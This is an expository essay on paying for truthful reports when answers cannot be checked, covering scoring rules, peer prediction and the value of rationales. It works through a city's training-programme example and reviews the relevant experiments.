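# Truthful reporting when beliefs come with reasons or evidence

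## How can a truthful report be rewarded when the answer cannot be checked?

Information elicitation without verification is the study of how to pay for honest answers when the payer will never learn the true ones. The field spans economics and computer science, and its applications include product ratings, peer grading, data labelling and forecasts about the distant future. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025) reviews more than 25 payment schemes. The schemes differ in detail, but in all of them the payer replaces the missing answer with something observable, usually another participant's answer, and pays each participant according to how well their answer fits it. Some schemes also collect the reasons or evidence behind each answer, which gives the payer more information but may also let participants influence the standard that determines their own pay.

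Suppose a city spends a year training unemployed residents, without running a randomised trial, and then wants to know whether the programme raised employment. The city can count the trainees who found work but not those who would have found work anyway, and no later event will reveal that number. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) uses the effects of policies as one of its main examples of an unverifiable question. Lehmann explains that these effects are hard to verify because policymakers rarely see what would have followed from the decision they did not take.

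So the city turns to reporters, who are people or AI systems that have looked into the matter. Each reporter has a belief, meaning a probability that the programme worked, and the city wants them to report it truthfully. To pay them for doing so, the city needs a label, meaning something to stand in for the true answer when it scores a report.

### If the answer were going to come out

Suppose the city will learn next year whether the programme worked. It can then pay each reporter the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. A reporter who gives a probability of 0.9 that the programme worked scores ln 0.9 = -0.105 if it did and ln 0.1 = -2.303 if it did not.

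Suppose a reporter believes the probability is 0.6. Reporting 0.6 has an expected score of 0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4 = -0.673. Reporting 0.9, perhaps to sound decisive, has an expected score of 0.6 × ln 0.9 + 0.4 × ln 0.1 = -0.984. The exaggeration raises the score a little in the likely case and lowers it much more in the other. For any belief p and report q, the expected score p ln q + (1 - p) ln(1 - q) has a single peak, where p/q = (1 - p)/(1 - q), which simplifies to q = p.

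A payment formula with this property is called a proper scoring rule. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the distribution they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a lower expected score. Many reasonable-looking payment formulas are not proper. If the city paid q dollars when the programme worked and 1 - q dollars when it did not, the reporter who believes 0.6 would expect 52 cents from reporting 0.6 and 60 cents from reporting 1. Anyone whose probability was not exactly 0.5 would therefore do best by reporting 0 or 1.

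Log scores are negative, but the city can add a constant to every score, or multiply every score by the same positive number, without changing which report is best. This lets it turn penalties into payments and make them large enough to cover a reporter's work.

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, adapted the idea to groups. Reporters come one at a time, see the current probability and may change it. Under this market scoring rule, each reporter receives the score of their own report minus the score of the previous one, so a reporter who leaves the probability unchanged earns nothing. If our reporter believes the probability is 0.6 and moves it there from 0.5, they gain ln(0.6/0.5) = 0.182 if the programme worked and lose 0.223 if it did not, an expected gain of 0.020.

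The sponsor's total payment stays small because the intermediate scores cancel. If one reporter moves the figure from 0.5 to 0.6, a second moves it to 0.8, and the programme turns out to have worked, their payments are 0.182 and 0.288. These add up to ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.470, which is what one reporter would have earned for moving the figure straight from 0.5 to 0.8. Someone who can report more than once might still profit from misleading the others first. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that the standard guarantee against this covers conditionally independent signals, meaning pieces of information that are unrelated to one another once the true answer is fixed.

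### Paying for agreement

The city, however, has no outcome to put into these formulas, and no chance of getting one for the training programme. Even a small chance would help, because a proper scoring rule remains proper when the payer applies it only with some probability, as Lehmann notes.

Betting on employment with and without the training doesn't solve the problem, because such bets track correlation rather than causation. Srinivasan and colleagues give the example of a health measure that governments can pass only when mortality is high. Traders would rightly expect more deaths where the measure is in force, even if it saves lives. Paying a flat fee removes the reason to lie, but it also removes any reason to do the work.

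When the answer cannot be checked, a report can only be compared with other people's reports. The simplest method, output agreement, rewards two people when their answers match. Its best-known use is the ESP Game of 2004, in which two players who could not communicate typed labels for the same image and scored when they typed the same word. The game produced labels for over a hundred million images. But a player who recognises a woodcock is better off typing "bird", because the partner may not know the species.

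Waggoner and Chen (2014) showed in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge* that output agreement supports an equilibrium in which people answer from their common knowledge, meaning what they all know, all know that the others know, and so on. They also showed that no other scheme can guarantee more specific answers unless its designer assumes something about how the participants' information is related. Their proof uses a case in which one participant is well informed and the others know only the shared background. The others' reports do not vary with what the informed participant saw, so no payment based on those reports can give that participant a strict incentive to reveal it.

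Waggoner and Chen construct a case in which two players, each trying to guess what the other will say, both give the wrong answer even though both are certain of the correct one. This happens because each has to allow for what the other might not know.

*Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) gives an example about products of high or low quality. Its numbers carry over directly to the city's case, where they illustrate the same difficulty. Everyone starts out giving the programme a 0.5 chance of having worked. Each reporter then studies a different group of trainees and sees a good sign or a bad one. A good sign has probability 0.85 if the programme worked and 0.45 if it did not, because some groups do well regardless.

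A reporter who sees a bad sign lowers the probability that the programme worked from 0.5 to 0.21. The chance that the next reporter saw a good sign is then 0.21 × 0.85 + 0.79 × 0.45, or about 0.54. The first reporter therefore thinks that the programme probably failed but that a colleague will probably report success, and so says "good" under output agreement.

According to *Peer Truth Serum* (Faltings, Jurca and Radanovic, 2017), simple matching works on the condition that each person considers their own observation the most likely one for a peer too. Two people counting customers in the same restaurant at the same moment meet this condition. The reporter with the bad sign does not, because that reporter sees only a 0.46 probability that a peer also has a bad sign. But a weaker condition holds here: seeing a bad sign raises the probability of a bad sign for a peer from 0.35 to 0.46 and lowers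 the probability of a good one.

### Peer prediction

In a 2005 paper in *Management Science*, Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser found a way to use that shift. They called their method peer prediction, a name that now covers all schemes that pay reporters according to how their reports relate to those of other reporters.

The city must know the shared starting point and the 0.85 and 0.45 figures. Each reporter privately says whether they saw a good or bad sign. From this report, the city calculates the chance that someone who really saw that sign would give of a colleague seeing a good one, which is 0.71 after a good sign and 0.54 after a bad one. It then picks a second reporter, the reference reporter, and applies the log score to this forecast, using the reference reporter's answer as the label.

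| Sign the reporter saw | Expected score for saying "good" | Expected score for saying "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Good | -0.60 | -0.66 |
| Bad | -0.75 | -0.69 |

The honest report does better in both rows, provided that the reference reporter is honest. Saying "bad" now commits the reporter to a forecast of 0.54 instead of 0.71, rather than to a bet that the colleague will say "bad". A reporter whose honest answer is "bad" believes 0.54. This is an ordinary forecasting problem about a colleague's answer, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty. The reporter doesn't have to calculate anything, but must trust the city to do the calculations correctly.

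This step's only requirement for the signs is that different signs lead to different forecasts. Miller and colleagues call this stochastic relevance and show that it fails only by coincidence. The step demands more of the city, which has to know the prior and the reliability of the signs, and the reporters have to hold the same beliefs about both. The incentive in the example is also small. To make an honest "bad" worth ten dollars more than a false "good", the city would have to multiply the scores by about 150. The gap between the best and worst payments would then be roughly 135 dollars, most of it due to luck.

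Drazen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, published in 2004, drops the requirement that the payer know the prior, though reporters must still share one. The payer asks each reporter for an answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer earns more if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more frequent than the group predicted. Suppose that 40% of reporters say the programme failed, when the typical prediction was 30%. Each of them earns ln(0.4/0.3) = 0.29. The other 60% say it worked, when the typical prediction was 70%, and each loses 0.15. The payer also rewards accurate predictions. Honesty pays because someone who holds an opinion takes it as evidence that the opinion is widespread, and therefore expects others to underestimate how widespread it is. The original proof needs an unlimited number of reporters (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016, *Putting Peer Prediction Under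 the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*), but later versions work with small groups.

### What "truthful" promises

Researchers call all of these schemes truthful, but their guarantees differ quite a lot in strength. With a visible outcome and a proper scoring rule, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever anyone else does, at least for a reporter who cares only about the expected payment and not its riskiness. That guarantee no longer holds when a colleague's report replaces the outcome.

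The usual substitute is a Bayesian (or Bayes-Nash) equilibrium. A reporter's strategy is a rule for what to say given what they know. A set of strategies, one for each reporter, is an equilibrium if no reporter expects to gain by switching alone, given their own information and the others' strategies. It is strict if any reporter who switched alone would expect to lose. Peer prediction makes honesty a strict equilibrium, so honesty is a reporter's best strategy if they expect the others to be honest, but not necessarily otherwise.

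When people report in sequence and later reporters read earlier reports, the theory has to cover what they conclude from them. A perfect Bayesian equilibrium therefore specifies both beliefs and strategies for every possible history, including histories that should never occur. In the city's example, the first honest reporter can only arrive at 0.65 (after a good sign) or 0.21 (after a bad one). If that reporter announces 0.9, the next reporter has to interpret it. Srinivasan and colleagues allow the next reporter either to ignore such a report or to treat it as though it came from one of the possible signs. That response determines whether the first reporter gains by announcing 0.9.

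Many results guarantee less than exact honesty. A scheme is epsilon-incentive compatible if, with everyone else honest, no reporter can expect to gain more than some small amount ε by misreporting. This limits the gain from a lie but not its size, and a sizable lie may gain little because expected scores are nearly flat around their peak. Suppose the label is a reference reporter's probability r, and a report of q is paid r ln q + (1 - r) ln(1 - q), which is the log score averaged over r. The best report is then the value of r the reporter expects on average. Someone who believes 0.6 but expects the label to average 0.65 does best to say 0.65, and gains only about 0.005 over reporting 0.6. A scheme with ε = 0.01 can therefore leave room for reports that are five percentage points off.

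### When everyone says the same thing

Honest reporting may not be the only equilibrium. Suppose all the city's reporters agree to say "good" without opening a file. Each then earns ln 0.71 = -0.34, which is more than the average of -0.63 they would earn if everyone were honest. A reporter who said "bad" instead would earn ln 0.54 = -0.62, so no one gains by deviating, and the city learns nothing from the reports.

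Economists call an equilibrium uninformative when reports do not depend on what anybody saw. Waggoner and Chen proved that such equilibria are virtually unavoidable. Without the signals, the payment rule still defines a game, which has an equilibrium under very weak conditions, and reporters can play that equilibrium and ignore their information. A designer can still try to make uninformative equilibria unattractive. When there are two possible signals, Kong and colleagues choose the scoring rule and adjust the payments so that honesty pays more than any other equilibrium. They need to know the prior, which has to favour one signal over the other. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) shows that if the designer does not know the prior, no truthful scheme can rule out well-paid equilibria in which everyone swaps the names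 of the answers in the same way. Such swapping would take a good deal of coordination, and the paper concludes that it is very unlikely in practice.

Blank agreement can arise without coordination. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) models people who hold graded impressions but must answer "high" or "low", under output agreement, which pays them for matching. Each impression is the sum of a shared component and private noise, both centred on zero. Suppose the agreed cut-off for "high" is 0.1. Someone with an impression of 0.11 should say "high", but knows that about half of the 0.11 is probably noise, and so gives a colleague only a 0.48 chance of being above 0.1. The better answer is "low". As people near the cut-off switch to "low", the effective cut-off rises, say to 0.13, and the next group has the same reason to switch, until everybody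 says "low" about everything. Only a cut-off of exactly zero avoids this drift, and any small error would start it moving.

The most common remedy compares behaviour across many similar questions and subtracts the agreement that would arise if people gave the same answer to all of them. This removes the incentive to give uniform answers in many of the cases that Frongillo and colleagues examine, though the designer often loses control over where the cut-off settles. The remedy also requires many similar questions, which a city with only one training programme does not have.

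There is little evidence on how people behave under such payments. Kong and colleagues describe an online experiment by Gao and others in which participants told the truth more often for a flat fee than for peer-prediction payments. But the task took almost no effort, and participants weren't told that honesty was an equilibrium, so the result is weak evidence of how paid experts would behave on tasks that require real work. Lehmann judges the evidence too weak to recommend these schemes for use yet, and puts much of the blame on their complexity.

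The more encouraging results in that review come from Karger and others, who used a simpler method, reciprocal scoring, to estimate how policies would affect COVID-19 deaths. In a separate randomised experiment with 1,284 participants, they told one group that it would earn most by predicting the forecasts of a team with an excellent record. That group's answers were significantly more accurate than those of people with no incentive for accuracy. Lehmann suggests that participants may have taken the strong team's forecasts as close to the truth. If so, much of the gain came from the quality of the forecasts used for scoring, and scoring against the reports of better informed people may help more than using a cleverer formula.

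### What reasons and evidence change

So far each reporter has given only a word or a number. The city could also ask for the employment records, the comparison group and the argument that connects them to the verdict. It could then see whether two reporters who both say 0.65 studied the same trainees or different ones, which it cannot tell from the numbers alone. Sharing evidence could also help with the lone expert in Waggoner and Chen's proof, whose knowledge no comparison with uninformed colleagues can reward. Once the expert shares the records, the colleagues can take them into account, and their reports can begin to reflect what only the expert knew.

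But those colleagues' reports are the label. In classical peer prediction, the first reporter cannot influence the label, because the reference reporter answers in private and relies on a separate signal. Miller and colleagues give an example without this separation, in which an admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make the outcome agree with her rating by submitting a negative one. A reporter whose evidence reaches the reference reporter has less influence than that, but the city still needs to know whether the evidence can change the label that determines the reporter's payment, and by how much.

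## What does a rationale add that a probability leaves out?

The city's best reason to collect evidence, despite the risk to the label, is that reporters often rely on the same sources.

Suppose two reporters look into the training programme, again starting from a probability of 0.5. Their evidence is easiest to combine in log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 - p), which is 0 when p = 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by how many times more likely an item of evidence is if the programme worked than if it did not. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each conditionally independent item adds its own amount to the log odds.

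Reporter 1 has payroll records for the trainees (item A, worth +0.8) and interviews with employers (item B, +0.4). These add up to 1.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.77. Reporter 2 has the same payroll records and figures from a neighbouring city where unemployment fell without any programme (item C, -0.2). These add up to 0.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.65.

If the city adds the two reporters' log odds, it gets 1.8, or a probability of 0.86, but this counts the payroll records twice. The correct total for A, B and C is 1.0, or a probability of 0.73. Reporter 2 adds only item C to Reporter 1's evidence, and C counts against the programme, so the second report should have lowered the city's probability from 0.77 to 0.73 instead of raising it to 0.86.

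The city could not tell this from the two probabilities alone. The right answer would be 0.86 if the reporters had no evidence in common, and 0.77 if Reporter 1 had all of Reporter 2's evidence. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.71 however much their evidence overlaps. That is close to the right answer here, but an average can never exceed the more confident of the two reports, even when the reporters have separate evidence for the same conclusion.

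A rationale explains which pieces of information a belief rests on. If both reporters list their items, the city can see that A appears twice and count it only once. One list would not be enough, because the city would still not know which of those items the other reporter also had.

### A model of overlapping information

Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Why*, build a general model of this problem. They divide all the information into atomic pieces and sort them by exactly which reporters hold them. In the example, both reporters hold A, only the first holds B, and only the second holds C. A reporter's signal is the sum of the pieces that reporter holds.

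Reporters speak in turn and read all the earlier reports. Each signal then splits into an old part, with the pieces that some earlier reporter had, and a new part, with the pieces that none of them had. The first reporter's signal is all new. For Reporter 2, the old part is A and the new part is C. No piece can appear in two new parts, so the new parts are conditionally independent and their log odds add up correctly to give 1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0. The model defines a rationale as whatever reveals the pieces of a signal, so that later readers can separate old from new.

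How much this helps depends on how informative the signals are. Each signal follows a normal distribution with variance σ², centred on +μ if the true answer is yes and on -μ if it is no. A single signal moves the log odds towards the truth by an average of m = 2μ²/σ², called the signal strength, with a variance of 2m. Every pair of reporters shares the same fraction ρ of their signals, called the overlap.

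Take first a reader who sees t beliefs and no rationales. Each belief already takes the earlier reports into account, but the reader can work backwards to the shift that came from each reporter's own signal. Adding up these shifts gives tm on average, which is too much whenever signals overlap. Overlap makes the reporters' errors move together, and this inflates the variance of the sum from 2tm to 2tm(1 + (t - 1)ρ). Dividing the sum by 1 + (t - 1)ρ brings the variance back to twice the mean, the ratio that holds for a single signal. The correct expected shift is therefore

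tm / (1 + (t - 1)ρ).

A reader who also has the rationales can add up the new parts without any discount. The expected shift is then mF, where F is a sum of t terms:

F = 1 + (1 - ρ) + (1 - ρ)^(1+a) + (1 - ρ)^(1+2a) + ...

The first reporter contributes a full signal, and the second contributes the fraction 1 - ρ that is new. Each later contribution is (1 - ρ)^a times the one before, where a is between 0 and 1 and controls how fast new information runs out.

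With three reporters, an overlap of 0.5 and a = 1, beliefs alone give 3m/(1 + 2 × 0.5) = 1.5m. Rationales raise this to m(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.75m. Adding the beliefs together would give 3m, twice what they justify. The table shows the expected shift for other numbers of reporters with the same overlap.

| Reporters | Beliefs only | With rationales, a = 1 | With rationales, a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
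| 1 | 1.00m | 1.00m | 1.00m |
| 2 | 1.33m | 1.50m | 1.50m |
| 3 | 1.50m | 1.75m | 1.85m |
| 5 | 1.67m | 1.94m | 2.28m |
| 10 | 1.82m | 2.00m | 2.63m |
| Unlimited | 2.00m | 2.00m | 2.71m |

When a = 1, rationales reduce the number of reporters needed but do not raise the limit on how much evidence the reports can convey. It would take seven reporters without rationales to match three with them, and 31 to match five. This case can be pictured as a fixed pool of evidence worth 2m, of which each reporter has seen a random half. Enough reporters will together have seen the whole pool, and the average of enough beliefs without rationales will also reflect all of it.

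When a = 0.5, any two reporters still share half of their information, but more of that overlap comes from pieces that many reporters hold. Each additional reporter therefore brings more new information. Bare beliefs still cannot exceed m/ρ = 2m, because averaging does not remove the error in a piece that everyone has relied on. Rationales raise the limit to about 2.71m, and four reporters who give them are enough to exceed 2m. If m is 1, the limit rises from log odds of 2 (a probability of 0.88) to about 2.71 (0.94).

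Rationales add nothing at either extreme of ρ. With no overlap, there is no shared evidence to separate out, and both formulas give tm. Both give m when the overlap is complete, because everybody has the same signal. The gain from rationales is largest in between. For three reporters and a = 1, it is about 8% at an overlap of 0.1, 17% at 0.5 and 4% at 0.9.

These figures probably understate how much rationales would help a real city, because the model's baseline is a reader who lacks rationales but knows ρ, which is the same for every pair of reporters. That reader would not simply add 1.2 and 0.6. Given an overlap of 0.5, the reader would divide the sum, 1.8, by 1.5 and get 1.2. This is still above the correct 1.0, because a standard discount can't account for the shared item being the most favourable one. A city that had to guess ρ could do much worse.

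In other respects, the model's rationales are better than real ones, because they reveal the exact pieces of evidence and every later reader understands them perfectly. A written paragraph may leave out a source, or describe the payroll records in such a way that nobody recognises them as the same ones. The model uses bell curves with equal variances mainly to keep the algebra manageable. Its reporters also never misread their evidence, so a rationale cannot expose a mistake in reasoning, though catching mistakes is surely one of the main reasons for asking people to explain themselves. A rationale in this model tells its author nothing new and helps only other people, so reporters who find it a chore to write one will need to be paid for it.

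Srinivasan and colleagues leave experimental tests to future work. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, study explanations of how AI models behave, but their approach is also useful for thinking about such tests. They value an explanation by how much it can improve a specified decision, and one of their measures is an upper bound on how well anyone could do using the explanation. mF is a bound of this kind, and experiments are needed to find out how much of it people actually achieve.

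### Reasons that nobody reads

One of the clearest experimental results comes from McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), and it doesn't depend on overlap between rationales or even on anyone reading them. In *Why Is That Relevant?*, they hired people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. In the standard version, workers chose one of four answers, from "definitely not relevant" to "definitely relevant". In the rationale version, they also had to paste in two or three sentences from the page that supported their answer.

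The experiment covered 700 pages. In each version, five workers judged each page, and about 415 different people took part. The researchers did not screen the workers or include test questions. They compared the answers with those of trusted assessors from TREC, a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, and at first ignored the pasted sentences.

When answers were reduced to relevant or not relevant, individual workers were right 65% of the time in the standard version and 80% of the time in the rationale version. Calling every page relevant would have scored 54%, so each worker in the standard version provided rather little information. On a finer three-way scale, the figures were 47% and 64%. Combining five workers' answers narrowed the gap to 86% against 92%, but three workers who had to give rationales still did better than five who did not.

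McDonnell and colleagues suggest that an unread excerpt could help because finding a plausible one for a random answer takes at least as much effort as doing the job properly, and because workers may fear being caught. Workers who had done at least 20 tasks took only slightly longer with a rationale, averaging 29 seconds instead of 27.

Another explanation is that careless workers avoided the rationale version. Both versions paid five cents, and workers could choose what to work on. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), a longer report on the same experiment, raises the possibility that some workers expected the rationale version to take longer and so avoided or abandoned it. A partial check on about 43% of the data found a similar mix of experienced and inexperienced workers in both versions. With rationales, accuracy rose from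 61.5% to 74.7% among inexperienced workers and from 63% to 78.5% among experienced ones. So differences in experience do not explain the result, but differences in care or honesty still could.

The effect may also depend on the kind of reason. Kutlu and colleagues describe an image-labelling study by Chang and others in which asking for free-form justifications, without using them further, did not improve accuracy. An excerpt has to come from the page, which makes it easy to check and harder to fake but limits what workers can express. A passage can show that a page is relevant but not that it is irrelevant, because the relevant part might be elsewhere. Some workers who judged a page irrelevant wrote "N/A". The city's reporters would have the same difficulty if they searched hard for signs that the programme worked and found none. Their failure to find any would be informative, but they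 would have no document to attach.

In a pilot study with 70 pages, the workers agreed with one another and with one of the researchers, but not with the official answers. Those answers came without explanations, and the researchers never found out what had gone wrong. They used a different set of pages for the main study.

### Reasons for a second reader

In a third version of the experiment, a second worker did read the rationale. The first worker judged the page and pasted an excerpt. The second then saw the page, the first worker's answer and the excerpt, confirmed or changed the answer, and added a sentence or two explaining why.

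Reviewers would have found some of the corrections hard to make confidently from the answer alone. For a search on adopting a dog, one worker marked a page "definitely not relevant" but pasted in a passage about rescue dogs that needed homes. The reviewer concluded that the page was useful and reversed the answer. Another worker rejected a page for the same search and quoted its list of animals, which were mostly pigs, and the reviewer of that answer agreed with the rejection.

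One judge and one reviewer together reached 85% accuracy, about the same as five workers in the standard version. With four reviewers per page, accuracy was 96%. The first judges had been right on 78% of pages. Reviewers corrected wrong answers on another 18% and never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

It is hard to say how much of this came from the excerpts, because the experiment had no version in which reviewers saw the first answer without its excerpt, and having to write down their own reasons may have made the reviewers more careful. Five workers who gave excerpts without seeing each other's also reached 96%, after the researchers discarded answers whose excerpts had little in common with the rest. But Kutlu and colleagues report that this filter lowered accuracy when some of them tried it again in a 2018 study.

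In *MicroTalk*, Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues tested whether reasons help on harder questions, where most workers get the answer wrong and adding more workers does not help. Workers justified their answers, and others then reconsidered theirs after reading an argument for the opposite answer. This generally made answers more accurate, but it cost more. According to Kutlu and colleagues, the *MicroTalk* team found that with a fixed budget, hiring more workers gave better results than paying for justifications.

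In Chen, Bragg and colleagues' *Cicero* (2019), workers argued with each other in a live discussion. On a task that involved identifying relationships stated in text, individual accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier argument systems. On a word-association task with many possible answers, Chen and colleagues report a rise from 66.7% to 98.8%. In all of these experiments, anyone could find the right answer by thinking carefully about the material, whereas the city's reporters might hold records that nobody else has seen.

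### When explanations mislead

Reading someone else's reasons can help people learn. In *Language and Experience* (2025), people who received written advice from earlier players needed a median of 2.25 attempts at a game, compared with 4 for those without it. The advice helped most in games whose rules were hard to discover by playing. But the study compared advice with no help at all, so it does not separate the value of an explanation from the value of just being told what to do.

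Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2024), in *Explanations*, did make that separation. They had 466 people answer 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed funds earn higher returns after fees than passive ones. Each person recorded a spoken explanation for each answer, typically about half a minute long, which produced 6,910 recordings. In the main experiment, 1,103 other people answered the same questions and could then revise their answers after seeing a speaker's answer. On some questions they saw only that answer, and on others they also heard the explanation. Speakers could earn a bonus only if the listener ended up with the right answer, so they had no reason to mislead.

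Seeing another person's answer raised accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%. Seeing the answer and its explanation raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. The explanation therefore added about 3.4 percentage points, a useful but modest gain.

All of that gain came from listeners who started out wrong and met a speaker who was right. They switched to the right answer 42.8% of the time after seeing only the speaker's choice, and 55.8% of the time after also hearing the explanation. Explanations did not protect listeners who started out right and met a speaker who was wrong. These listeners switched to the wrong answer 23.1% of the time without the explanation and 22.9% of the time with it.

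The most interesting comparison for the city is with a further experiment, in which listeners saw the speaker's answer along with how certain the speaker was, on a scale from 0 to 100. Seeing this number did not significantly change how often they followed the speaker, whether the speaker was right or wrong. So the explanations gave listeners information that a statement of confidence did not. Most of the explanations' effect came from the words. People who read a transcript switched to the right answer 8.1 percentage points more often than those who saw only the speaker's answer, which is 62% of the effect of the recording.

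Graeber and colleagues then sorted the arguments in the recordings. Sound arguments appeared in 55.8% of the explanations that mistaken listeners heard from correct speakers, but in only 4.7% of those that correct listeners heard from mistaken speakers. About half of the latter contained a fallacious argument. Some of the fallacies were still persuasive. The most common argument for active funds was that their managers can react quickly to the market, and hearing it made correct listeners over 20 percentage points more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

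The quality of the arguments explained at most a quarter of the difference between the two groups of listeners. The richness of the explanations (how detailed, well organised and suited to the question they were) explained about 60%. Listeners followed richer explanations more often, and richness was a fairly good guide to the truth in this experiment because explanations of right answers tended to be richer.

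Rich language is a guide that a speaker can fake. In a 2026 revision of their paper, Graeber and colleagues varied the richness of the language. Listeners followed the richer versions more often, even when independent readers judged the arguments to be identical. In the overlap model, two rationales that list the same pieces of evidence would have the same effect, but real readers may give more weight to the better written one.

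Reasons can also lose information as people pass them on. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, found that people who pass on a claim by word of mouth tend to keep the claim and drop what they heard about its reliability. A reporter who has read that the payroll records favour the programme, but cover only a few dozen trainees, may pass on only that the records favour it. The next reader would then recognise item A as old information but give it the wrong weight.

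False reasons are harder to take back than false numbers. In the experiments in *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), false numbers had little or no effect on what people believed, while false stories had a substantial residual effect. If the city discovers that one reporter's probability rested on a forged document, it can drop that probability from its total, but it can't undo the rationale's effect on everyone who has read it.

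The speakers in the finance experiment wanted their listeners to get the answer right. Graeber and colleagues warn that the link between richness and truth may weaken, or even reverse, when speakers have an incentive to persuade, and note that conspiracy theories are often very rich in detail. A reporter has an incentive to persuade if their pay depends on a label that readers of the rationale will help set.

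## How can reporters be paid for their reasons as well as their beliefs?

Questions whose answers eventually become known are the easiest place to start. Suppose the city allocated places on the training programme by lottery and will know within a year whether the programme raised employment. It can then score every report against that result, which no rationale can change. The city still has to persuade reporters to do the work of writing down their reasons, and to give their real ones.

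### A contest for explanations

People sometimes complain that a prediction market gives an estimate without explaining it. Hanson answered that a sponsor could pay for an explanation. In a market on many linked events, standard methods can explain the estimate for one event in terms of the others. Hanson suspected that many people would find this inadequate, so he suggested a contest instead.

The city might offer $1,000 for the best explanation of the current probability. Anyone can enter by publishing an explanation and posting a bond of, say, $100, while other people bet on which entry will win. When entries close, the city adopts the explanation with the highest price. To settle the bets, it picks a random moment from the final day, draws two entries with chances equal to their prices at that moment, and pays a trusted judge to choose the better one. The author of an earlier entry can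 then accuse the winner of copying, and whoever loses the dispute loses their bond. With these amounts, false accusations lose money on average as long as the chance of a mistaken ruling is below about one in ten.

The city needs the judge to make only one comparison, however many people enter. Someone asked why the judge should not just see the two favourites, and Hanson replied that this would give people more reason to manipulate the prices.

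Another reader objected that the contest selects the explanation that most satisfies the judge, which may not be the most accurate or informative. Hiding the judge's identity would help only partly, because entrants could still exploit common biases. A third pointed out that the contest depends on a trusted judge who can compare two explanations, but no trusted judge can answer the hardest questions.

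The contest also does little to prevent double counting. Its winner explains the market's estimate, but may not know why any particular trader moved it. If Reporter 1 raised the probability because of the payroll records and never entered the contest, Reporter 2 would still not know that they had both relied on the same source.

### The deliberation mechanism

In *Tell Me Why*, Srinivasan and colleagues tie the payment for a rationale to the belief it supports. Their deliberation mechanism adds a supervisor, a paid reader who updates a public probability after each report.

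Reporters arrive one at a time. Each reads all the earlier reports and the supervisor's announcements, combines them with their own evidence, and submits a probability. They also decide whether to write a rationale, which takes time and effort worth c. The supervisor reads the report and announces a new probability to the city. Once the outcome is known, the city pays everyone.

Let s₀ be the probability that the starting estimate gave to the actual outcome, and let s₁, s₂ and so on be the probabilities that the supervisor's successive announcements gave to it. Reporter t receives

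β × (ln sₜ - ln sₜ₋₁),

where β is a multiplier in dollars that the city can set separately for each reporter. This is Hanson's market scoring rule, except that the city applies it to the supervisor's announcements instead of the reporters' own numbers. The supervisor receives the log score of every announcement, less the score of the starting estimate:

(ln s₁ - ln s₀) + (ln s₂ - ln s₀) + ...

Suppose Reporter 1 moves the supervisor's probability that the programme worked from 0.5 to 0.77, and Reporter 2 then moves it to 0.73, the correct probability given items A, B and C together. If the programme worked, Reporter 1 earns 0.430β and Reporter 2 loses 0.050β. If it failed, Reporter 1 loses 0.770β and Reporter 2 earns 0.150β. Based on their own beliefs, Reporter 1 expects to earn 0.152β and Reporter 2 expects to earn 0.004β.

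Della Penna (2026) says in *Beyond Self-Resolution* that paid advice should influence the decision but not the label that determines the adviser's pay. This design fits that distinction because a rationale can strongly influence the supervisor, but the label is the outcome itself.

### Why reporters keep their reasons to themselves

The supervisor does best by announcing what they believe, because each announcement earns a log score minus a constant. A supervisor who trusts the reporters and has no evidence of their own should adopt the latest reporter's probability, because that reporter has read everything the supervisor has read and has additional evidence.

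Reporters then have no incentive to give their reasons. Reporter 1 can move the supervisor to 0.77 just by stating 0.77. Describing the payroll records and the interviews would have the same effect but take, say, $20 worth of work. So Reporter 1 leaves them out, and the other reporters leave out their reasons too.

The supervisor would prefer to have the rationales because they help later reporters avoid double counting, and the supervisor earns more when later reports are more accurate. In the overlap model with a signal strength of m = 1, an overlap of 0.5, a = 1 and a starting probability of 0.5, rationales raise the supervisor's expected score for the third announcement from 0.275 to 0.308.

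Srinivasan and colleagues solve the problem by having the supervisor promise in advance to leave the public probability unchanged whenever a report comes without a rationale. A reporter who writes no rationale then earns nothing, and the city sets β high enough for the expected payment to exceed c. They prove that under these conditions there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which every reporter writes a rationale and everyone is honest.

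The multiplier has to rise quickly as new information runs out. For the same values of m, overlap and a, these are the amounts needed to cover a writing cost of $20:

| Reporter | Expected improvement in log score | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.201 | $100 |
| 2 | 0.074 | $270 |
| 3 | 0.032 | $620 |
| 5 | 0.007 | $2,750 |

The model fixes the order of arrival. If reporters could choose when to arrive, someone with evidence nobody else had would want to wait for a larger multiplier. The city could prevent this by giving all five reporters the $2,750 multiplier, but it would then expect to pay them about $900 in total for $100 worth of writing.

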